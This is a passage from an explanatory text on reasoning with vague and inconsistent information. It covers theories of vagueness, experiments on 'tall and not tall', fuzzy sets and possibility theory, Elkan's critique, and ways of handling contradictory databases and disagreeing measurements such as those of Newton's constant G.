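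| Theory | Is John in his early years at 29? | Premise 2 of the sorites | What vagueness most resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | Yes or no, but nobody can know which | False, because of one unknowable day | Uncertainty |
| Supervaluationism | Neither true nor false | False, though no particular day is the exception | Imprecision, in language |
| Degree theories | Partly true | Almost true | None of the other three |

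An agent can recognise vagueness without choosing between these three theories, because under all of them more facts about John would not settle a borderline case. Defining the phrase would settle it, though an epistemicist would add that the definition may change what the phrase means.

### Experiments on "tall and not tall"

Vagueness can also look like inconsistency. People often describe someone of middling height as "tall and not tall", which has the form of a contradiction. Subvaluationism, the mirror image of supervaluationism, counts a statement as true if it is true on at least one precisification, so both "tall" and "not tall" are true of a borderline person. This requires a logic that tolerates contradiction.

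Alxatib and Pelletier tested what people accept. They showed 76 students at Simon Fraser University in Canada a picture of five men in a police line-up, who appeared to be between 5 ft 4 in and 6 ft 6 in tall. The students marked four statements about each man as true, false or "can't tell". Opinions were most divided about the man of 5 ft 11 in:

| Statement about the 5 ft 11 in man | True | False | Can't tell |
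|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |

More students accepted the apparent contradiction "tall and not tall" than rejected it, and fewer accepted it for the shorter and taller men. Of the 34 who accepted it, 22 also accepted "neither tall nor not tall", so many did not distinguish the two statements.

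In *Contradictions at the borders* (2011), the philosopher David Ripley found a similar pattern with a different word and a finer scale. He showed 149 students at the University of North Carolina seven pairs of shapes, each a circle and a square. The circle was far from the square in the first pair and touched it in the last. Each student saw one of four sentences, such as "The circle is near the square and it isn't near the square", and rated it for every pair from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree).

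Average agreement was just above 2 at both ends and peaked at 4.1 for the third pair. But students disagreed about which pair was most borderline, which flattened the average. Students' highest ratings averaged 5.3, and more than half gave at least one pair a 6 or 7. Only 14 students gave every pair a 1, as would be expected of someone who thinks contradictions are never even slightly true.

These results count against some simple explanations. If people rated sentences by their degree of truth, a contradiction could be at most half true, and their highest ratings should be around 4. The word also can't simply have changed its meaning halfway through the sentence, as "you" does when a speaker turns from one listener to another. Some of Ripley's students saw "The circle both is and isn't near the square", in which "near the square" occurs only once, and their highest ratings were not significantly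 different. Ripley thinks a subtler change is one of the more plausible explanations, in which people judge the two halves one after the other and apply a slightly different standard to each.

The experiments also don't show that people believe in true contradictions. If the man of 5 ft 11 in were both tall and not tall, "he is tall" and "he is not tall" should both be true. Only three of the 76 students marked both as true, while 16 marked both as false. Ripley, who defends a theory on which borderline contradictions are true, acknowledges that it has to explain why agreement was not higher, which is the opposite of the problem its rivals face.

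Alxatib and Pelletier propose that people read vague words in two ways. By itself, "tall" means tall on every precisification (way of making the word precise), because this is the more informative reading. "Tall and not tall" could not be true on that reading, so people switch to a weaker one, tall on some precisifications and not on others, which describes a borderline case. This explains the 11 students who marked "tall" and "not tall" as false but "tall and not tall" as true. It is less good at explaining the 19 who accepted the combined sentence but marked one half true and the other false. In a rival model by Égré, people perceive height with some random error and compare it with a personal standard, which can shift between "tall" and "clearly tall".

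Epistemicists can explain part of the evidence. Alxatib and Pelletier describe an earlier study by Bonini and colleagues in which one group of Italian students gave the smallest height at which it is true to call a man tall, and another gave the greatest height at which it is false. In the first trial, the averages were 178.3 and 167.2 cm, a gap of 11 cm. Bonini and colleagues suggest that people believe in a sharp boundary but avoid committing themselves near it. Caution could also explain why students in the line-up study rejected both "tall" and "not tall". It doesn't explain why 34 of them accepted "tall and not tall", since a cautious person who believed in a sharp boundary would reject that description of anyone.

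An agent should not discard "he is tall and not tall" as inconsistent, because the speaker probably means that the man is of middling height, which is useful to know. If one witness calls a suspect tall and another says he was not, they may have seen the same man of 5 ft 11 in. Asking each for a height in centimetres would show whether they disagree. "John is 37 and 43" is different, because no borderline age could make both numbers seem right.

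### Six situations that produce borderline cases

An agent that finds a doubtful case still has to work out whether a vague word caused the doubt. Dubois and colleagues describe six situations in which cases divide into clear examples, clear counterexamples and a group in between. All but the first can arise even when the category is sharp.

| Situation | Example | What would settle the case |
|---|---|---|
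| The word applies by degrees | Is a man of 179 cm tall? | Nothing, unless someone defines "tall" |
| The agent does not know the boundary | A new clerk does not know the age limit for "junior" staff | Looking up the rule |
| The case is close to a known boundary | A pupil scores 10 out of 20, and the pass mark is 10 | Nothing is unsettled, because the pupil passed |
| People use different boundaries | Two doctors define a symptom differently | Agreeing on a definition |
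| The agent lacks facts about the case | Is John over 40, if he is between 37 and 43? | His birth certificate |
| The description has too few categories | Which employees speak French, in a file that lists only age and department? | Adding a column for languages |

In the last two situations, the information about the person is imprecise, and more facts would remove the imprecision. In the pass mark example, no information is missing. Calling the pupil a borderline pass only adds that the mark was close to a fail.

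Defenders of the three theories disagree about which situation "tall" belongs to. Degree theorists place it in the first and epistemicists in the second, though in the epistemicists' view nobody can look up the rule. Dubois and colleagues put supervaluationism in the second too, since it also keeps the ordinary laws of logic without locating the boundary. They think part of the controversy comes from criticising a method designed for one situation as if it were for another. People often confuse degrees of truth, which belong to the first situation, with degrees of uncertainty, which belong to the second and fourth.

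Differences in where people draw a word's boundary are especially easy to miss, because each person may feel sure what the word means. Henkind (1986), in *Imprecise Meanings as a Cause of Uncertainty in Medical Knowledge-Based Systems*, found more than a dozen definitions in the medical literature for *pulsus paradoxus*, an abnormally large fall in blood pressure when a patient breathes in. Suppose a diagnostic program treats this sign as evidence of tamponade, in which fluid presses on the heart. Two doctors examine the same patient, whose pressure falls by 12 mm Hg. One requires a fall of at least 10 mm Hg and reports the sign, while the other requires at least 13 and does not. The program then rates tamponade as likely from the first doctor's report and unlikely from the second's.

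Neither doctor is unsure, and each definition is sharp. Henkind thinks such words cause more trouble than obviously subjective ones like "lethargic", because doctors wrongly assume everyone uses them the same way. The program could avoid the problem by asking for the size of the fall instead of whether the sign is present. It would also have to specify which pressure to measure. Some doctors use the systolic pressure, the peak at each heartbeat, and others use the difference between the peak and the lowest pressure, so even two exact numbers might not be comparable.

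## Putting a vague description into numbers

An agent that recognises that a word is vague may still need a number, for example to search a database for tall people. It can choose a cut-off, such as counting everyone who is at least 180 cm as tall, or it can treat people as tall to different degrees.

A cut-off is easy to apply and check, and it works with ordinary logic. It is the better choice when the outcome has to be yes or no and people need to know it in advance, as with the minimum height for a fairground ride. But it creates a sudden jump that the everyday word does not have. A search with a cut-off of 180 cm finds someone of 180.1 cm and misses someone of 179.9 cm. A cut-off can also misrepresent what someone said, since a witness who called a man tall may not have had 180 cm in mind. Grading avoids the jump and lets the search list the best matches first, but somebody has to choose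 many numbers instead of one.

### Fuzzy sets

The usual way to grade a term is with Zadeh's fuzzy sets. An ordinary set either contains an object or does not. A fuzzy set gives each object a membership degree, a number from 0 to 1 for how well the term fits it. Suppose that a man is not at all tall up to 170 cm and completely tall from 190 cm, and that between these heights his membership degree rises in a straight line:

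Tall(h) = (h − 170) / 20

A man of 175 cm is then tall to degree 0.25, and a man of 180 cm to degree 0.5. Under the standard rules, "A and B" has the smaller of the two statements' degrees, "A or B" has the larger, and "not A" has 1 minus the degree of A. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* entry, many researchers still call this system "the fuzzy logic", although logicians have since developed many others.

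Smets distinguishes membership degrees from probabilities, although the two look alike. A membership degree describes how well a known object fits an ill-defined set, while a probability describes how likely an unknown object is to belong to a well-defined set. If a nurse has just measured a man at 180 cm, his height is known, and a membership degree of 0.5 describes how well "tall" fits him. If the question is whether the next man to enter the room will be at least 180 cm, the limit is sharp, and we are uncertain about who will come in.

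Some questions involve both vagueness and uncertainty. To find the probability that the next man will be tall, Zadeh averages the membership degrees. If the man is equally likely to be 180 cm (membership 0.5) or 190 cm (membership 1), the probability is 0.75. Smets considers it unresolved whether such a probability should be a single number or itself be fuzzy.

### From "tall" to a range of heights

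Often an agent hears the vague word first and wants to know the height. Possibility theory is designed for this. A possibility distribution π gives every possible world a degree from 0 (ruled out) to 1 (fully possible), and at least one world must have degree 1. The agent can then calculate two measures for any statement A with sharp limits:

- Possibility: Π(A) is the largest value of π among the worlds where A is true.
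- Necessity: N(A) = 1 − Π(not A).

In the simplest case, every degree is 0 or 1. A statement is possible if it is true in at least one of the remaining worlds, and necessary if it is true in all of them. For the host who knows that John's wife is Joan or Ann, "John's wife is Joan" is possible but not necessary, while "John is married" is both. An agent that knows nothing about A gives both A and its denial a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 0, so it does not have to treat ignorance as a probability of 1/2.

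Zadeh (1978), in *Fuzzy Sets as a Basis for a Theory of Possibility*, proposed a way to get such a distribution from a vague word. If all the agent knows is that John is tall, the possibility of each height is the degree to which a man of that height is tall:

π(h, given "John is tall") = Tall(h)

The same number has a different meaning depending on what the agent knows. When the agent knows that a man is 180 cm tall, Tall(180) = 0.5 means that "he is tall" is half true. When the agent knows only that John is tall, "John is 180 cm" is either true or false, and 0.5 is the degree to which that height is possible given the description. Smets therefore prefers to state the principle as "if Tall(h) is x, then the possibility of h is x", which puts the two degrees on the same scale without treating them as the same thing.

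The principle is only safe when the agent has no other information about John's height. It gives 230 cm a possibility of 1, because "tall" fits a man of 230 cm perfectly, even though hardly anyone is that tall. If the agent also knows how common each height is, Dubois and Prade multiply the probability of each height by its membership degree, then rescale the results to add up to 1. This correctly makes 230 cm very improbable.

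### Is a man of about 180 cm tall?

Suppose a colleague says that John is about 180 cm, and the agent wants to know whether he is tall. Both descriptions are now vague. Let the possibility of each height, given "about 180 cm", rise from 0 at 170 cm to 1 at 180 cm and fall back to 0 at 190 cm. Smets gives the formula for combining this with "tall":

Π(John is tall) = the largest value, over all heights h, of min(Tall(h), π(h))

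For each height, the agent compares how well "tall" fits that height with how possible the height is, and takes the smaller number. It then finds the height where this number is largest. The same calculation for "not tall" gives the necessity.

| Height | Tall | Not tall | Possibility of this height | Smaller value for "tall" | Smaller value for "not tall" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175 cm | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
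| 176.7 cm | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | **0.67** |
| 180 cm | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 183.3 cm | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | **0.67** | 0.33 |
| 185 cm | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Above 180 cm, greater heights fit "tall" better but are less possible. The two lines cross at 183.3 cm, where (h − 170)/20 = (190 − h)/10 = 2/3, so the possibility that John is tall is 2/3. By symmetry, the possibility that he is not tall is also 2/3, so the necessity that he is tall is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

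The gap between 1/3 and 2/3 comes from the word "about". If the agent knew that John was exactly 180 cm, the possibility and the necessity would both be 0.5, because the only uncertainty left would be how well "tall" fits him. With a sharp cut-off at 180 cm and the same vague report, the possibility would be 1 and the necessity 0, so the agent could conclude nothing about whether John is tall. In this case, treating "tall" as a matter of degree gives a more useful answer than the cut-off does.

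### Possible but not probable

Zadeh's best-known example of the difference between possibility and probability uses the number of eggs Hans eats for breakfast. The possibility of each number is how easily Hans could eat that many eggs, and the probability is how likely he is to eat that many.

| Eggs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
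| Probability | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hans could easily eat four eggs but never does. The probabilities add up to 1, while the possibilities add up to 6 because several options can be fully possible at once. The rules for combining options also differ. The probability of two or three eggs is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, but the possibility of five or six is the larger of 0.8 and 0.6, which is 0.8, because being able to eat six eggs does not make it easier to eat five.

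Possibility still limits probability, since what is impossible is also improbable. Dubois and Prade (2015), in *Practical Methods for Constructing Possibility Distributions*, add that what is certain should be probable, so a probability should lie between the necessity and the possibility. This applies to statements with sharp boundaries. The 1/3 and 2/3 for "John is tall" also depend on how well "tall" fits, so they are not bounds on a probability.

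The example has a weakness as an introduction to possibility theory, because how easily Hans can eat six eggs is a physical fact about him, whereas the possibility that John is 180 cm depends on what the agent has heard. Zadeh acknowledges this, saying that "degree of ease" is only figurative in cases like John's. The example shows that possibility and probability can differ, but not that an agent's doubts about John's height need a measure other than probability.

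### Degrees of truth and degrees of belief

Fuzzy logic can give wrong results when people use it for ordinary uncertainty. Elkan's *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (1994), published with replies from supporters and critics, started a long dispute about this. In one reply, Christopher deSilva and Yianni Attikiouzel imagine that a plane carrying John Doe has crashed in a remote place, and nobody knows whether he survived. If "John Doe is alive" gets a value of 0.5, so does "John Doe is dead". Fuzzy "and" takes the smaller value, so "John Doe is both dead and alive" also gets 0.5, when it should get 0.

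This is a good objection to using degrees of truth for beliefs, but not to using them for vague words. "John Doe is alive" is either true or false, and the agent lacks the information to tell which. In possibility theory, "alive" and "dead" each have a possibility of 1, while "both dead and alive" has a possibility of 0 because no possible world makes it true. Dubois explains in *Uncertainty Theories, Degrees of Truth and Epistemic States* that how many degrees of truth to allow is a matter of convention, but a lack of knowledge is not.

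The two kinds of degree also combine differently. In fuzzy logic, the degrees of the parts always determine the degree of the whole, which isn't true of degrees of belief. If a melon is red inside with probability 0.5 and green outside with probability 0.8, the probability that it is both could be anything from 0.3 to 0.5, depending on how the two features are related.

Elkan used the same melon to argue against fuzzy logic. If the evidence that it is red inside has strength 0.5 and the evidence that it is green outside has strength 0.8, fuzzy logic gives "it is a watermelon" a strength of 0.5. Elkan thought the strength should be higher, because the two signs support each other. Dubois, Prade and Smets replied that he had defined a watermelon as a melon with both features, and that having both cannot be more probable than having one. They are right about the example, but they accept his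 broader claim that no fixed rule can combine degrees of uncertainty.

Elkan doubted that the line between partial truth and uncertainty is clear enough for so much to depend on it. He asked, for instance, whether "around 1.80 m" is imprecise in the same way as "tall". They differ, since "tall" depends much more on whom we compare John with. The plane crash example still shows that treating a belief as a partial truth can lead to plain mistakes.

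### Elkan's theorem

Elkan's main argument was a proof that fuzzy logic collapses into ordinary logic, with only the values 0 and 1, if it keeps one apparently harmless equivalence. Take two ways of saying that if John is 3 metres tall, he is tall:

1. It is not the case that John is 3 metres tall and not tall.
2. John is tall, or he is neither 3 metres tall nor tall.

In ordinary logic these two sentences are equivalent. Suppose John is 180 cm tall, so "John is 3 metres tall" has degree 0 and "John is tall" has degree 0.5. The first sentence then has degree 1 − min(0, 0.5) = 1, and the second has degree max(0.5, min(1, 0.5)) = 0.5. The two degrees would be equal only if "John is tall" had degree 0 or 1, and the same argument applies to any other statement.

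Supporters of fuzzy logic replied that they had never accepted the equivalence. Zadeh called it a disguised form of the law of excluded middle, which says that every statement is either true or false. That law fails in a graded logic, since "John is tall or not tall" is true only to degree 0.5 if John is 180 cm tall. A review of *Elkan's theoretical argument, reconsidered* (2001) calls the result "almost obvious".

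That answers the charge that fuzzy logic is inconsistent. Elkan responded with the more practical concern that engineers often simplify a set of rules into a form that is equivalent in ordinary logic, and could change a fuzzy system's results without noticing. Anyone who grades a term therefore has to check which rewritings leave the results unchanged, which isn't necessary with a sharp cut-off.

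### Where the numbers come from

It is hard to justify calling a man of 180 cm tall to degree 0.5 rather than 0.4. Smets notes that a probability of 0.7 has a clear meaning as the price of a fair bet, and that membership degrees have been seriously criticized for lacking an equally accepted meaning. Dubois and Prade reply that no one can say how to measure membership until someone specifies what the degrees are for. They might express closeness to a typical case, a cost or a frequency.

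Engineers often adjust the numbers until a device works. Elkan mentions the controllers in a camcorder's image stabiliser and in the automatic transmission of the 1994 Honda Accord. He found that such controllers typically had fewer than 100 rules, and argued that they succeeded because a small set of rules is easy to tune. If so, their success is little evidence that any particular degree is right for a word like "tall".

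Another option is to ask people. Elkan suggested that the degree to which 180 cm is tall could be the probability that someone would call a person of that height tall, which would make membership a kind of probability. If people's cut-offs were spread evenly between 170 and 190 cm, half of them would call a man of 180 cm tall, and the percentages at other heights would match the straight line used for John. Dubois and Prade accept this reading but point out that the probability then describes what people mean by "tall", not how tall John is.

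In Alxatib and Pelletier's line-up study, 46% of students said the 5 ft 11 in man was tall, but only 25% said he was not tall. This is a problem for the standard fuzzy rule for "not", which would give 54%. It is equally a problem for the idea that each person has a single cut-off, because everyone who did not find the man tall should then have found him not tall.

DeSilva and Attikiouzel went further than Elkan and claimed that any system for reasoning under uncertainty must follow the rules of probability or contradict itself. They relied on a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox. Dubois and Prade object that Cox assumed that the degree of belief in a statement fixes the degree of belief in its denial. This assumption does not hold in possibility theory, so the theorem does not refute that theory.

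A Bayesian can handle the example of John without possibility theory. If the probabilities of his height have the same triangular shape as "about 180 cm", his average membership degree in "tall" is 0.5. A man measured at exactly 180 cm also has a degree of 0.5, so the average doesn't show how much less the agent knows about John. But the Bayesian can keep the full distribution of heights, which does show the difference. Possibility theory has a clearer advantage in cases like the cube factory, where nothing favours one distribution over another.

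### When only the order matters

An agent can avoid defending exact numbers by using only their order. It may not know whether 180 cm is tall to degree 0.4 or 0.5, but still be sure that "tall" fits 185 cm better. Taking the larger or smaller of two values requires only this order. If the agent squares every number in the calculation of John's possibility, the result changes from 2/3 to 4/9, but the ranking of the options stays the same, and the best height is still 183.3 cm. Dubois and Prade describe a range of scales, from a ranking of possible worlds, through a short list of levels, to numbers that one can multiply.

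The replies to Elkan contain some evidence that exact numbers can matter very little. The computer scientist B. Chandrasekaran describes an experiment with Mycin, a medical program from the 1970s that attached degrees of certainty to its rules. When researchers made these degrees coarser, Mycin solved the same cases just as well. Chandrasekaran credits this result to Mycin's medical knowledge, which was good enough to make the right answers clear.

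The ordinal reading still requires some arbitrary choices, because the formula for John compares degrees from two different scales. The agent has to put both descriptions on a common scale, for example by deciding whether 185 cm fits "tall" better or worse than it fits "about 180 cm". Squaring only the degrees for "tall", which is how Zadeh represents "very tall", keeps their order but lowers the possibility from 0.67 to about 0.54 and moves the best height to 184.6 cm. Necessity also requires a way to reverse the scale, which 1 − x does for numbers.

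### "Likely" and other vague probabilities

Words such as "likely" are vague descriptions of uncertainty. Zadeh grades how well each probability fits such a word, just as he grades how well objects fit other vague words. In his example of "very likely", a probability of 0.6 or less does not fit at all, 0.8 fits to degree 0.25, 0.9 fits to about 0.77, and 1 fits perfectly.

Different readers would draw very different curves. Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, gave an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his office wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Kent meant a probability of about 65%, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

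In reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), "likely" means a probability of 66–100%, "very likely" 90–100% and "unlikely" 0–33%. This fixed scale turns a vague word into an imprecise one, as a company does when it defines "early years" as under 30. Authors who follow the scale at least mean the same thing by the same word.

Readers often do not follow the IPCC's definitions of its probability terms. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested the wording in 24 countries for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014). People generally took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their interpretations were closer to the official ones when the numerical range appeared beside the term. Printing the range each time therefore seems better than relying on a table elsewhere in the report.

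A fixed scale also lets us calculate with the words. Dubois and Prade treat "Mary is probably young" as setting a minimum degree of certainty that she is young. If "young" means 25 or under and "probably" means at least 0.66, every age up to 25 has a possibility of 1 and every higher age a possibility of 0.34.

In *Computation with Imprecise Probabilities*, Zadeh posed the harder problem of estimating Vera's age. She has a son in his mid-twenties and a daughter in her mid-thirties, and mothers are usually between about 20 and about 40 when a child is born. If the children are 25 and 35, Vera would be 45 to 65 based on her son's age and 55 to 75 based on her daughter's, so she is probably 55 to 65. The probability depends on what "usually" means. If it means at least 90% for each birth, each has at most a 10% chance of breaking the rule, so the chance that both fit it is at least 80%. If it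 means only "likely" on the IPCC's scale, which is at least 66%, the guaranteed minimum falls to 32%.

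## Finding contradictions and reasoning in spite of them

The ages of Vera's children gave two overlapping ranges for her own age. But if her son were 15 and her daughter 40, the same rule about mothers would put Vera between 35 and 55 and also between 60 and 80. No age fits both ranges, so the agent would have to doubt one of the children's ages or accept that one of the births was an exception to the rule.

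A set of statements is inconsistent if it is not jointly satisfiable, meaning that no possible world makes all the statements true. The agent has to test the whole set, because comparing statements two at a time can miss a contradiction. For example, any two of "John is 37 or 43", "John is not 37" and "John is not 43" can be true together, but all three cannot. The same was true of the robot's three distances between a chair, a table and a door.

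Testing a large set of statements for contradictions can take a lot of work. Thirty independent yes-or-no statements already give more than a billion possible worlds. Programs called satisfiability solvers can usually avoid checking every world, but some sets are still too hard for them.

### Contradictions that are only apparent

"John is 37" and "John is 43" contradict each other only if they are about the same man at the same time and use the same method of counting age. If a clerk recorded the first in 2019 and the second in 2025, both may have been correct at the time. Adding the date to each entry removes the conflict.

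Different definitions can have the same effect. In the traditional Korean way of counting, a baby is one year old at birth and gains a year every New Year's Day, so the same man can be 37 by one count and 39 by another. The two doctors who disagreed about *pulsus paradoxus* also had different definitions. A third possible cause is a borderline case, as with the two witnesses who disagreed about whether a suspect was tall. In all these cases it helps to ask for something more basic, such as a date of birth instead of an age.

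Before repairing an apparent contradiction, an agent should check whether the statements differ in time or meaning, because if they do, the repair would throw away correct information. An agent can nearly always invent such a difference, so it also needs some evidence that the difference is real, such as the dates on the files.

### Why anything follows from a contradiction

Suppose the contradiction is real, and one file gives John's age as 37 while another gives it as 43. Classical logic then allows a proof of any statement at all, for example that John owns a yacht:

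1. John is 37, according to the first file.
2. So John is 37 or he owns a yacht, because an "or" statement is true if at least one of its halves is.
3. John is not 37, because he is 43 according to the second file.
4. So John owns a yacht, because step 3 rules out the other half of step 2.

The same steps prove that he does not own a yacht. Logicians call this explosion. It happens because a conclusion follows from premises if it is true in every world where the premises are all true. When the premises contradict each other, there is no such world, so there can be no counterexample and every conclusion follows.

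People rarely reason like this, and a database that only looks up entries does not either. The danger is greater for a program that draws conclusions from thousands of entries, because one wrong birth date could in principle make all its answers worthless.

Inconsistency is in a sense too much information, while ignorance is too little. An agent that knows nothing about John's age has 121 possible worlds left and can conclude almost nothing. Each new piece of information removes some worlds, and an agent that accepts both files has removed all of them. Neither agent can say how old John is, but the first needs to learn more, while the second has to withdraw or weaken something it has accepted. A birth certificate showing that John is 43 would help the second agent see which entry to withdraw, but adding the certificate would not make the files consistent, since the entry "37" would still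 contradict it.

### Three statements about John

Suppose a database contains three statements:

- John is 37.
- John is 43.
- John has children.

To find which statements cause the contradiction, the agent can look for minimal inconsistent subsets. These are inconsistent groups of statements that become consistent if the agent removes any one member. The only such group here is "John is 37" and "John is 43", so the statement about children is not involved.

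To find out what it can still believe, the agent can look for maximal consistent subsets. These are consistent groups that would become inconsistent if the agent added any other statement from the database. There are two:

- John is 37, and John has children.
- John is 43, and John has children.

A cautious agent accepts only what follows from both groups, namely that John has children and is 37 or 43. This turns the inconsistency into imprecision. Two of the 121 possible ages remain, and the agent can reason with them as with any other disjunction.

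The conclusion that John is 37 or 43 relies on at least one of the files being right. If he is 40, both files are wrong, and so is the conclusion. An agent that distrusts both files should keep only the statement about children and conclude nothing about his age.

The result also depends on how the information is divided into statements. If a clerk had entered "John is 37 and has children" as a single statement, the maximal consistent subsets would be that statement alone and "John is 43" alone. We could then no longer conclude that John has children, although nothing in the database contradicts it. This is a reason to store separate facts separately, but the more cautious result is sometimes right. If the file that gives 37 is about a different John, the children may also be that other John's.

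### Repairing the data or the answers

The simplest way to deal with a contradiction is to delete one of the conflicting entries. This is best when there is a good reason to prefer one source, such as a birth certificate over a handwritten form. The agent gets a precise answer, and later users do not see the contradiction. Without such a reason, choosing which entry to delete is a guess, and later users cannot tell that the remaining entry was chosen that way.

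Another option is to leave the data unchanged and give only answers that hold in every repair. A repair is a consistent version of the database that differs from the original as little as possible. Database researchers call this method consistent query answering. If repairs may only delete entries, the repairs of John's database are its two maximal consistent subsets. The program can still answer yes to "Is John under 50?", because that is true in both repairs. It gives no definite answer to "Is John over 40?", because that is true in one repair and false in the other.

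There can be a great many repairs. If each of 20 employees has two conflicting birth dates, there are 2²⁰ repairs, or just over a million. A program can find the consistent answers without constructing the repairs for many common types of question, but not for all. The basic method also treats every repair as equally good, so a mistyped date counts as much as one from a birth certificate unless somebody ranks the sources.

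### Belnap's four values

The logician Nuel Belnap suggested in the 1970s that a computer should keep track of what its sources have told it, which may differ from what is true. Each statement then has one of four values.

| Value | What the sources have said about the statement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| True | Only that it is true | John has children |
| False | Only that it is false | John is 40 |
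| Both | That it is true and that it is false | John is 37 |
| Neither | Nothing either way | John owns a yacht |

("John is 40" is false because each file implies that he is some other age.)

Gargov (1999), in *Knowledge, Uncertainty and Ignorance in Logic*, explains that the four values of Belnap's logic have two orders. In order of truth, "false" is lowest, "true" is highest, and "both" and "neither" lie between them. In order of knowledge, "neither" is lowest, "both" is highest, and "true" and "false" lie between them. Belnap's logic therefore distinguishes too much information ("both") from too little ("neither"). A single scale from false to true, like that of fuzzy logic, would have to put these two values somewhere in the middle.

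The logic prevents explosion by counting an inference as valid only if the conclusion has the value "true" or "both" whenever all the premises do. "John is 37" and "John is not 37" both have the value "both", and "John is 37 or he owns a yacht" has the value "true". But "John owns a yacht" has the value "neither", so step 4 of the proof is invalid. The agent can still reason about John's children as if there were no conflict over his age.

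The drawback of rejecting step 4 is losing a pattern of reasoning that is very useful elsewhere. A host who knows that John's wife is Joan or Ann, and then learns that she is not Joan, will want to conclude that she is Ann. Belnap's logic does not allow this, because another source may have said that she is Joan. A sensible compromise is to use the pattern when no conflict is known, and to withdraw the conclusion if one is found.

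Belnap's logic also calculates the value of a sentence from the values of its parts, which causes some of the same trouble as in fuzzy logic. "John owns a yacht or he does not" gets the value "neither", although it is true in every possible world. "John is 37 or 43" gets the value "both" because each half does, whereas it was a firm conclusion from the maximal consistent subsets. Belnap's values suit an agent that wants to record where its sources conflict before deciding how far to trust them. Consistent subsets give more useful conclusions once the agent assumes that one of the files is right.

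One can give a statement the value "both" without believing that the world is contradictory. According to Gargov, the fault could lie in the knowledge, in its correspondence with the world, or in the world itself. The philosopher Graham Priest believes that some contradictions are true, but Smets's assumption of a single, well-defined actual world rules this out.

### Comparing arguments

In an argumentation system, the agent constructs arguments for and against a statement, then determines which of them withstand the counterarguments. One argument can rebut another by supporting the opposite conclusion, or undercut it by contradicting one of its steps.

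Parsons gives a genetics example about the order of four loci (pieces of genetic material), a, b, x and y, along a chromosome. One laboratory has found that a lies above b. The results for x and y conflict, since some put x above y and others y above x. Another laboratory has found that a lies above x. The agent also has a rule of thumb that such pairs usually lie some distance from each other, so if a is above x, b is probably above x too.

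From this the agent can argue for two maps, a-b-x-y and a-b-y-x. In Parsons's system, the agent prefers a-b-x-y because the argument for a-b-y-x contradicts itself. That argument goes through x to show that b is above y, using the result that x is above y, but it then uses the opposite result to put y above x.

That preference is not very convincing. If the two pairs do lie some distance apart, b should be above y regardless of the order of x and y, and the two maps are equally good. The formal version of the rule can reach y only through x, so the preference comes from how somebody wrote the rule, not from the genetics.

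In the example, a third laboratory then reports that y lies above b. This supports a new map, a-x-y-b, which relies only on laboratory results. The map a-b-x-y still depends on the rule of thumb, so the agent now prefers a-x-y-b. Degrees of certainty can reverse this preference. If an argument is only as strong as its weakest step, and the agent gives the rule of thumb a certainty of 0.7 but the third laboratory only 0.5, then the agent prefers a-b-x-y, because its argument has a strength of 0.7 and the argument for a-x-y-b has 0.5.

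The main advantage of argumentation is that it shows which step to check. In this case, a geneticist would repeat the third laboratory's experiment. The main drawback is that the agent has to construct every possible argument, because one it overlooks could change the outcome. When the evidence is evenly balanced, the result depends mostly on how the agent ranks its sources and rules.

### Measuring how inconsistent a database is

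One simple measure of inconsistency is the number of minimal inconsistent subsets. A consistent database scores 0, and the one about John scores 1. The measure is useful for checking whether a database cleanup is making progress, but it has several known defects.

Counting minimal inconsistent subsets ignores how many statements each contradiction involves. Suppose someone believes that one of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery will win, and also believes of each ticket that it will not. These 1,001 beliefs cannot all be true, but dropping any one of them removes the contradiction, so they form only one minimal inconsistent subset. They therefore score 1, the same as the database about John, although each belief is reasonable. A better measure scores each conflict as 1 divided by the number of statements in it, which gives 1/2 for John and 1/1,001 for the lottery.

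The score can also rise when the evidence improves. If a third file gives John's age as 43 and the agent counts each file's entry separately, there are two conflicting pairs instead of one, although the agent now has better reason to think he is 43. The agent could avoid this by counting the fewest entries it would have to withdraw to remove the conflict, which is still one, but the lottery also scores 1 on that measure.

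Neither measure depends on how far apart the statements are, so ages of 37 and 38 score the same as ages of 37 and 92. This may not matter for a rule that each employee has exactly one age, but it makes such measures useless for laboratory results, which almost never agree exactly.

### When measurements disagree

Two measurements rarely strictly contradict each other, because a standard uncertainty makes distant values improbable without ruling them out. Metrologists therefore compare the difference between two results with the standard uncertainty of that difference. If the errors are independent, the square of this uncertainty is the sum of the squares of the two results' uncertainties, as it was for the thermometer. If the errors also follow a bell-shaped curve and the laboratories have estimated their uncertainties correctly, the difference should exceed twice its standard uncertainty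 about 5% of the time, and four times that uncertainty about once in 16,000 comparisons.

Measurements of Newton's gravitational constant, G, fail this test badly. G determines how strongly two masses attract each other. Gravity between objects small enough to fit in a laboratory is extremely weak, which makes G hard to measure. *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2024), the latest report from the international group that recommends values for such constants, lists 16 measurements published between 1982 and 2019. Some of them agree very well and others do not. (All values of G below are in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻².)

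| Measurements | Values, with standard uncertainties | Difference | Combined uncertainty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Washington 2000 and Zurich 2006 | 6.674255 ± 0.000092 and 6.67425 ± 0.00012 | 0.000005 | 0.00015 | 0.03 |
| Two methods used by one Chinese group, 2018 | 6.674184 ± 0.000078 and 6.674484 ± 0.000077 | 0.00030 | 0.00011 | 2.7 |
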